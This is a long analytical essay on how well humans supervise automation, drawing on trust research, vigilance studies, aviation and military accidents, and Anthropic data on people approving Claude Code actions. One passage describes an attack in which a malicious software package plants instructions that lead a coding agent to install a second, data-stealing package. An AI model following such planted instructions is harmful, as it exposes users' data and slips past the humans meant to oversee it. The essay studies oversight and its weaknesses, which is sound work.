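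Supervisors base their trust in a machine partly on what other people say about it. Operators respond more slowly to a warning system that has given false alarms, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who heard gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred did not slow down in the same way.

Lee and See distinguish several ways in which trust formed like this can fail to match the machine. One is poor calibration, as when an operator expects the heater controller to fail once a year but it fails every week. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

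Resolution is how much an operator's trust changes when a machine's capability changes. Suppose one controller fails once a year and another once a week, and the operator trusts them almost equally. Her trust might be about right on average, but it doesn't help her decide which of the two to watch.

Trust is specific when it attaches to the right part of the machine at the right time. An operator might trust the controller during steady running but not during start-up, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. If her trust also falls when the steam supply becomes unsteady and recovers when the supply steadies, it has temporal specificity too. Muir and Moray's operators did moderately well, since their distrust of one component did not spread to another, although it did spread to other functions of the same component.

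### Signallers who rarely switch the system off

Students in these experiments learned to run an unfamiliar simulated plant in a few sessions, and their mistakes had no real consequences. Railway signallers in Britain, by contrast, have worked for decades with a system called Automatic Route Setting, which sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which train should go first when some are late. The system does not show which route it is about to set. Signallers rarely turn it off completely. If they expect a decision they dislike, they set the route themselves before the system can, or disable it on one stretch of track.

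Researchers watched experienced signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes each, recorded what they were doing, and gave them a questionnaire about trust. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that "monitoring" covered quite different behaviour. A signaller about to intervene sat forward with a hand on the trackerball, staring at one spot on the screen. Others sat back and followed the trains with their eyes.

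Signallers behaved very differently from each other even when their workstations were in nearly the same state. Those who differed in how often they intervened, or in how much time they spent away from signalling work, also differed on some aspects of trust, most notably whether they understood the system. In the laboratory, reliability and competence had mattered most.

This difference is partly to be expected, because railways don't install unreliable signalling. A signaller therefore has few failures to learn from, and reliability cannot explain much of the difference in trust between two people who use the same dependable system. Signallers' ability to predict what the system will do with a late freight train does vary. Jieun Lee adds that her students knew nothing bad could happen, while people running a real railway cannot ignore even minor errors. In Lee and See's terms, the students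 relied mainly on performance and the signallers on process. People can observe some of a new machine's performance in an afternoon, but they may need years to understand how it works.

### Do experienced programmers trust coding agents for good reasons?

For a programmer, the nearest equivalent to the pump's automatic mode is letting an agent act without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for how this changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stopped it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or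 is stopped.)

Anthropic attributes experienced users' extra interruptions to a change in how they supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom have anything to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic takes their interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". If so, these users differ from Muir and Moray's operators, who watched automation less when they trusted it.

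Some of Anthropic's other figures suggest that this trust is justified. When the company's own employees used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Calibrated trust would produce this pattern. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, which weakens the evidence.

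But habit could produce much of the same pattern. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to change a setting to stop the prompts, and Anthropic says that part of the rise may reflect people setting up the product as they like it. A user who already approved almost every request (the newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an approval rate of 93%) would notice little difference after turning the requests off. She might turn them off because she had learned that the agent was reliable, or because she was tired of approving requests.

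The experienced users are also unusual. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then, and their absence may explain part of the rise.

Supervisors also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The approval and interruption rates are also averages over all sessions, so they do not establish that the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt.

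The data needed to judge what Lee and See call the calibration and resolution of users' trust are missing. Judging calibration would require comparing users' trust with the agent's actual error rate. Judging resolution would require checking whether users supervise more closely on the kinds of task where the agent fails more. The nearest evidence, from other software that companies have built on Anthropic's models, suggests poor resolution. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring the complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but neither gives a reason to think that complex tasks need less supervision.

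Data from Claude Code also provide some evidence about temporal specificity. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already do more than people let them. The smooth growth also suggests that users extend their trust at their own pace and do not reassess it when the model changes. That is harmless if each model is better than the last at everything, but if a new model were worse at some task, users might be just as slow to lower their trust.

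### One good result as evidence for the next

Even a user who carefully updates her trust after every task has a harder time judging reliability than the dairy operator. Suppose an automatic pump has run for 300 hours without a fault. If its chance of failing in any given hour were 1%, a run this long without a fault would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This reasoning assumes that the next hour will be much like the last 300, which is usually true for a pump moving milk between the same two vats.

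Suppose an agent has completed 300 tasks correctly, of which 297 were changes to web pages and three were changes to a database. The next task is another database change. If only the three database tasks counted as evidence, the agent could be getting 63% of such tasks wrong and still have a 5% chance of getting all three right. The other 297 must count for something, because some of what makes an agent good at web pages presumably helps with databases. But the record doesn't show how much they count, and the programmer has no other way of telling.

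Regular errors are also easier to compensate for. In Lee's plant, the pump's constant error was to deliver 10% more than the operator requested, so an operator who worked this out could request less. A programmer can seldom apply one fixed correction to an agent's errors, because an agent that misunderstood one request may misunderstand the next differently or not at all.

Evidence about purpose and process does not make up for this. A pump's purpose is narrow enough for an operator to notice when she is using it for something else. A general coding agent is meant for almost any programming task, so knowing its purpose hardly narrows down what it will do well. A programmer can read the agent's plan and explanations to learn about its process, but she cannot use them to predict how it will handle an unfamiliar request, as a signaller can learn to do with the route-setting system. Her trust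 then rests mostly on past performance, and Lee and See would expect trust with a single basis to be fragile.

Unlike a pump, an agent can say when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions give the supervisor evidence about the current task that a record of earlier tasks cannot provide. However, Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, so a programmer cannot assume that all is well when it doesn't ask.

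Programming is also a favourable case, because people can run code and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, and that trust may develop more slowly there. Slower trust would be better in those fields, but a programmer who has learned over 750 sessions to let an agent work unprompted might well ask it to review her lease, and trust the review out of a habit she formed on work she could test.

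## How well do people watch a system that seldom fails?

The operators in Muir and Moray's simulated dairy looked at the pump less once they trusted it. On the supervisor model, this matters only if they then miss failures they would otherwise have caught. Psychologists were measuring something close to this long before that study. They began with people who had no machine to trust and whose only task was to watch for a faint signal that rarely came.

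### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. A submarine appeared as a small blip on the screen. The observers had long training and good reason to care about the result, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why.

He built a laboratory version of the task, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A thin hand moved round a white background in regular jumps, like the second hand of a clock, and now and then it made a double jump. For two hours, participants had to report every double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the crews of armoured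 vehicles. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which is now called the vigilance decrement. In many of them the whole decline took 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on telling people to stay alert.

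Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from the background, or only more reluctant to report those she is unsure of. False alarms help separate the two, since a more reluctant observer also raises fewer of them. Two teams that published such tests in 1963 got opposite answers. Klein and Feltmate discuss a third possibility, that the observer looks away or daydreams for a while. She then reports nothing, true or false, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes. The cause matters in practice because a clearer display will help someone who can't make out the signal, but not someone who is daydreaming.

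### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in tasks unlike a long watch. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). If we treat the targets as errors, the catch rate d fell from 93% to 70% as the error rate p fell from 50% to 1%. Someone who checks the output of good software, whether each section of an invoice or each line of a program, is also looking for rare errors.

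According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, eye-tracking studies suggest that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each picture, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to say that something is.

Even experienced searchers miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, who both search for things that turn up in well under 1% of cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for the 95% figure.

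Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one raised detection, and it also increased false alarms. It gave searchers short bursts of pictures in which targets were common and told them after each picture whether they had been right.

### Four meters and a green light

Most people who supervise automation also have other work to do. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment that put 24 adults in this position. Each flew a simple flight simulation on a computer, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The screen also showed four meters for temperature and pressure, which an automatic system monitored for them.

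Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the meters drifted out of place. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed it within four seconds. When the automation missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

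Participants completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. For some, the automation caught the same number of faults in each of the first ten blocks, either 14 of the 16 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. In the last two blocks, it caught no faults for anyone.

In the first block the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people whose automation had constant reliability caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of these faults, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the automation stopped working completely, the constant group improved but still did not catch up. The automation was equally reliable on average in both groups, so the difference came from how well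 people monitored it.

Within the constant group, whether the automation caught 14 faults or only 9 made no significant difference. This surprised the experimenters. If supervisors adjust their attention to how often a machine fails, they should have watched the second machine more closely, because it failed more than three times as often. The experimenters favoured the explanation that people form an opinion of a machine when they first meet it and revise that opinion only if the machine's behaviour changes. But the experiment had only 24 people spread over four versions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even the more reliable machine was very unreliable by industrial standards, since it missed one fault in eight.

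*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the best-known report of this research, covers two experiments with 40 people in total. Again, those with constant automation missed far more failures, and the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When people had only the meters to watch, however, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation was constant or variable. They could evidently see the failures, so in the busier version they missed them because they were not in the habit of looking.

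Researchers call this automation complacency, which means watching a system less closely than its risk of failure warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both experts and beginners show it, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Is it a mistake to look away?

Whether a supervisor is complacent depends on how much watching the risk warrants, which these detection rates cannot show. Neville Moray, who worked on the pump experiments, made this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000. To call behaviour complacent, they wrote, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes the passage in *Complacency*, an article on whether accident investigators should use the word.

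Attention is limited, so a pilot who is looking at the meters is not looking at the joystick target. If she divides her attention as well as possible, she will look at a reliable machine only occasionally and miss some failures that begin and end between looks. So a missed failure doesn't show that she looked too seldom. To show that, someone has to work out how often she should have looked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks in a flight simulation. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty than the others did, which is some evidence of complacency. But their penalty fell over time, when complacency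 should have raised it.

Moray and Inagaki are right about the logic. I.e. nobody can infer complacency from a low detection rate alone. Still, the people in the 1992 experiment probably did look too little. Those with variable automation caught many more failures and were no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the extra looks seem to have cost them almost nothing. (The experimenters had, admittedly, told everyone to concentrate on the other two tasks, and perhaps the constant group simply took them at their word.)

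### When does a check pay for itself?

The same reasoning applies to the clerk who compares invoices with the software's entries. Let c be the cost of checking one item and L the loss from one error. A check saves L only if the item is wrong, which has probability p, and if the clerk then notices, which has probability d. So checking one item pays only if

p × d × L > c

Suppose an error costs the firm $1,000, the clerk notices half of the errors, and each check takes $1 of her time. Checking is then no longer worth the money once the error rate falls below 0.2%, or one in 500 invoices. If an error cost $1 million, that threshold would be one in 500,000.

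The inequality leaves out the value of checks as evidence about p. It also assumes that the clerk knows L, but she may have very little idea of it for the errors that matter most.

Even a clerk who correctly weighs the cost of checking against the cost of errors may let more errors through when the software improves. Suppose a careful check of an invoice costs $4 and catches 90% of errors, a glance costs 50 cents and catches 30%, and each uncaught error costs $1,000.

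| | Software wrong 2% of the time | Software wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check: average cost per invoice, including uncaught errors | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| Glance: average cost per invoice, including uncaught errors | $14.50 | $4.00 |
| Careful check: share of invoices that end up wrong | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Glance: share of invoices that end up wrong | 1.4% | 0.35% |

With the old software, the clerk should check carefully, and 0.2% of the invoices end up wrong. With the new software, glancing costs the firm less, so she glances, and 0.35% end up wrong. The accounts contain 75% more mistakes, even though the new software makes a quarter as many errors and the clerk has behaved sensibly. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on checking than it loses on errors. If the errors caused plane crashes, the airline would save on checking, but the passengers would bear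 most of the loss and have good reason to object.

More errors get through only if the share that the checker misses grows by a larger factor than p shrinks. In the table, p falls to a quarter of its starting value while the missed share rises sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became fifty times rarer but the missed share only roughly quadrupled, from 7% to 30%, so the number of missed targets per 100 pictures fell from 3.5 to 0.3. That result suggests that better software should usually still mean fewer errors in the accounts, but searching pictures in a laboratory is a poor guide to how attentively programmers read permission prompts.

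### One dangerous command

Anthropic had been worried for some time about "approval fatigue", which its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company published a measurement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked with an agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

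Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused, which is 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance could account for an error of about two percentage points. Testers who met the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. (The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.)

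The fall from 17% to 5% looks like Mackworth's vigilance decrement, and fatigue may well be partly responsible. But fatigue explains only a small part of the overall result, since five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. Each tester also saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

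A likelier reason for the low starting point is that the testers had nothing to lose, since the project wasn't theirs and no command could have deleted anything they cared about. For them the interruption (c) was real and the possible loss (L) was close to zero, so by Moray and Inagaki's reasoning they may have been sensible to click yes. A programmer with access to her employer's customer database has more reason to read the prompt and would probably do better than 13.6%.

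Other features of the experiment probably made the testers do better than programmers would at work. Every tester got a dangerous command within a single session, whereas many real sessions contain none, and Wolfe's results suggest that people catch a smaller share of them as they become rarer. The command was also clearly dangerous. Simon Willison, an independent developer, describes one that isn't in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), his comment on Anthropic's article. A malicious software package could include instructions to download model files before running its tests, with a command that actually installs a second package and steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack. A person who saw the command in a prompt would have little chance of catching it either, because it looks like an ordinary step in setting up a project.

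Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing human approval with its own classifier, which looks better when people perform worse. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of how well auto mode resists attacks.

In a game where players decide whether to approve an agent's commands, people caught about two threats in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. That is roughly five times the share of testers who caught Anthropic's dangerous command. The commands were different, and people who choose to play such a game may know more about security than most. But the players also knew they were supposed to look for threats, while the testers were trying to get code written. The flight simulation produced a similar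 contrast, since people caught failures efficiently when they had only the meters to watch.

Inattention does not explain all of the players' mistakes. Some commands read a file of personal settings, which is harmless unless the programmer keeps passwords there. The game did not tell players whether their file contained any, and *scalex.dev* concedes that this made several prompts ambiguous. A real programmer would know what is in her own files, if she stopped to think about it.

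If the true catch rate is anywhere near 13.6%, a user checking the invoices already misses about 86% of the agent's errors, and her checking can hardly get worse. She therefore gets almost all of the benefit when the agent improves and almost all of the damage when it deteriorates, so her safety depends almost entirely on the agent's error rate.

### Why do users reject plans but approve commands?

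Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect checker would approve nearly all prompts. The 3% that users reject will also include commands that were safe but unwanted, so the rejection rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous ones they catch.

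Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work, so they are evidently capable of saying no to it. The inequality may explain why they reject plans more often than prompts. A plan appears once or twice in a task, so reading it takes little effort in total, and an error in it could waste the next hour. Prompts can arrive by the dozen, each about a single command that is almost certainly fine. A plan is also more likely to differ from what the user wanted, since the agent has had to guess at whatever her instructions left out, and she needs no special expertise to notice the difference.

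For the same reasons, the 39% is no reassurance about safety. Programmers often reject a plan simply because they want something different. A programmer may also examine a plan carefully, rightly approve it, and then click yes to a command that deletes the wrong folder while the plan is being carried out.

Many users have stopped seeing most of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users in the terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. For small losses this may be justified by the inequality, since the prompts take time and rarely stop anything. But a rule that allows every command of a certain kind will allow one that costs $1 million as well as one that costs $10.

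### Nineteen minutes into a drive

Uber paid people to sit behind the wheel of its self-driving test cars and monitor them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona. The street lights were on and the road was dry. The operator had been out in the car for about 19 minutes when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

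The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Smart Cities Dive reported from the findings that the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted where she was going. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for automatic braking to prevent it. For the more than four seconds in between, only a person already watching the road could have saved her.

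A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she had told investigators soon after the crash that she was monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use. Fortune (2019) reported after the investigation that she had been watching a video. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

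One crash can't show how often such operators look away, and choosing to watch a video is different from the involuntary drift in attention that Mackworth measured. But the job was much like his clock test. The operator had to watch for hours for an event that almost never came, with little to do in the meantime. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators in each car to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second person might have watched the road, or noticed that the first had stopped watching it.

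The operator had a steering wheel and a brake, and she needed no special knowledge to recognise a pedestrian. The condition in Sterz and colleagues' account that she most plainly lacked was control over her own attention. Moray and Inagaki's argument does not justify her inattention, since with a life at stake a glance at the road is worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to be needed. But their warning about blame does apply to Uber, which relied on one person's attention and did little to keep it on the road. The work of watching fell to the operator every minute of every shift, but the crash killed a pedestrian who had never agreed to the arrangement.

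## Can a supervisor still step in when the machine fails?

The operator in Tempe only had to look up and brake, which any driver can do. Many supervisors have a harder job when a machine fails. They must work out what has gone wrong, then do by hand something they may not have done for months. If they can't, the third premise of the supervisor model's argument is false, since noticing an error is little use if they can't stop or undo it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job makes people worse at diagnosing failures and taking over by hand.

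### The worst moment to take over

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that Bainbridge used "irony" for a solution that makes a problem bigger. Designers who think the operator is too unreliable to run the plant on an ordinary day still depend on that operator to take over when the automatic control fails, because this is one of the tasks they can't automate.

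Suppose a dairy operator has run the milk heater by hand for years. She knows how far to open the steam valve and how long the milk takes to respond. After a few years of automatic control, she has lost that skill. When she has to take over, she opens the valve too far, sees the temperature overshoot, and then closes the valve too far. She could avoid the swings by making small changes and waiting for each reading, but that takes time.

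The supervisor also needs to know what to do. People recall most easily what they use often, and operators learn to diagnose a plant by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have had that practice.

Even an expert needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Someone running a process has already made predictions and decisions about it, which she can use when something changes. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get this feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over from a failed automatic controller doesn't have that time to prepare. Something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so the usual actions may not work, and the operator needs more skill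 than on an ordinary day even though she has less.

A controller can also hide a fault while it develops, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco point out in their account of Bainbridge's work (*The Human Side of Automation*, 2005). If scale builds up inside the dairy's heater, the controller opens the steam valve a little further each day, so the thermometer shows nothing unusual. One morning the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The milk starts to cool, and only then does the operator learn of the problem.

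Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. That is a problem for a firm that automated partly to save on skilled staff. The dairy may still be safer with the controller, provided that emergencies become rarer faster than operators get worse at handling them. Strauch's later review, *Ironies of Automation*, borrows Bainbridge's title and credits her with predicting problems that later caused accidents.

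### Out of the loop

Bainbridge's paper reported no experiment, but in 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experimental test of part of its argument. They studied the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising automation do worse when they have to take over a task than people who were doing it all along. Two possible causes are lost skill and poor situation awareness. Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

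Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that works out recommendations from stored rules. The system had five levels of control. At the lowest, people decided alone. At the second, the system gave advice. At the third, it acted if the person agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the person objected. At the highest, it made the decisions itself. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

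People who had worked under full automation were slower to recover than those at the intermediate levels. They also understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic facts about it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Lost skill is unlikely to explain the result, because nobody had years of practice at this task. The experiment therefore isolates one part of Bainbridge's argument, but a slow choice of route in a laboratory is very different from an emergency.

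If passivity is the problem, designers could leave people some of the work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber examined which part to leave them. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as everything was working. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. This is relevant to coding agents, since programmers commonly plan and review the work and leave the agent to carry it out.

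A supervisor needs time as well as understanding to step in. In a paper on automated driving, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. At 70 miles per hour, the car would travel about 470 metres in 15 seconds and about 1.25 kilometres in 40.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

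On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also dropped the protection that normally keeps a pilot from flying at so steep an angle to the oncoming air that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

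The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew mostly needed to hold its attitude and engine thrust steady. Instead the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

Valid airspeed readings had returned within about a minute, according to the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The aircraft therefore responded to its controls for most of the descent, but the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The captain returned about a minute and a half into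 the emergency and had to work out what was happening from instruments that made little sense to him.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. When the automation could not cope with the conditions, it suddenly handed control to people who had been monitoring a quiet flight. However, the co-pilots may never have learned the necessary skills, rather than having lost them. The BEA found that neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. In this respect, they resembled the later generation of operators that Bainbridge had worried about.

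One crash can't show how often this happens. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on the same family of aircraft and kept control, so a sudden handover doesn't always end in disaster. The crew that crashed was also flying at night, in turbulence, with a misleading stall warning. A better warning or an hour of the right training might have saved the flight.

### One minute to say no

The crew of a Patriot battery, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, may only have to stop a launch. That looks much easier than flying an aircraft, as the crew of Flight 447 had to do. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003,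 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal automatically, had a fault that the jet's crew didn't know about.

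Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were operating in automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. On either account, a person could have prevented the launch. The crew had about one minute to decide, which was plenty of time to fire or hold fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

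But they had little reason to wait. Their display showed a missile coming straight at them, and a real one could have killed them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley and colleagues report that Army inquiries criticised this training for its rote drills, which taught operators a set response to each cue. An operator trained to respond to the display as the software does adds very little as a check on it.

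Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that a person could check again before the system fired. Then a battery detected what seemed to be a ballistic missile but was electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18.

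An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The director had the power to stop the missile, but Hawley doubted that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F-18. The standby rule, an extra human check, had also contributed to the failure by creating a new way to fire by accident.

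The Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Operators had less reason to be suspicious than that figure suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the two aircraft hit were roughly 0.005% of the total. With 60 batteries operating, it estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a battery could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Operators had to decide within a minute whether to doubt a system that was right nearly every time.

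Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly with success. The Defense Science Board nonetheless recommended giving operators more control. A major general described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley agrees that crews need much more expertise, but points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for a person to authorise each shot. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific permission, which in Hawley's view effectively took the system out of combat.

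### Do doctors and programmers lose their skills to AI?

The evidence on pilots and missile crews doesn't settle whether working with automation makes an already skilled person worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this question in doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the video screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

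Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Given the sample size, the fall of six percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

After AI was introduced, the date of the appointment determined whether a patient's examination used it, so doctors couldn't reserve it for difficult cases. But the comparison between the periods before and after the introduction has no similar safeguard. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also a lower rate than before its introduction. Since such systems usually raise detection, something besides lost skill may have changed.

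Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose an ability. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the marker and searched the screen less carefully. That would be closer to inattention than to lost skill, and a doctor might recover from it quickly. The study can't show which happened, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

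*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs when an agent's code fails. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

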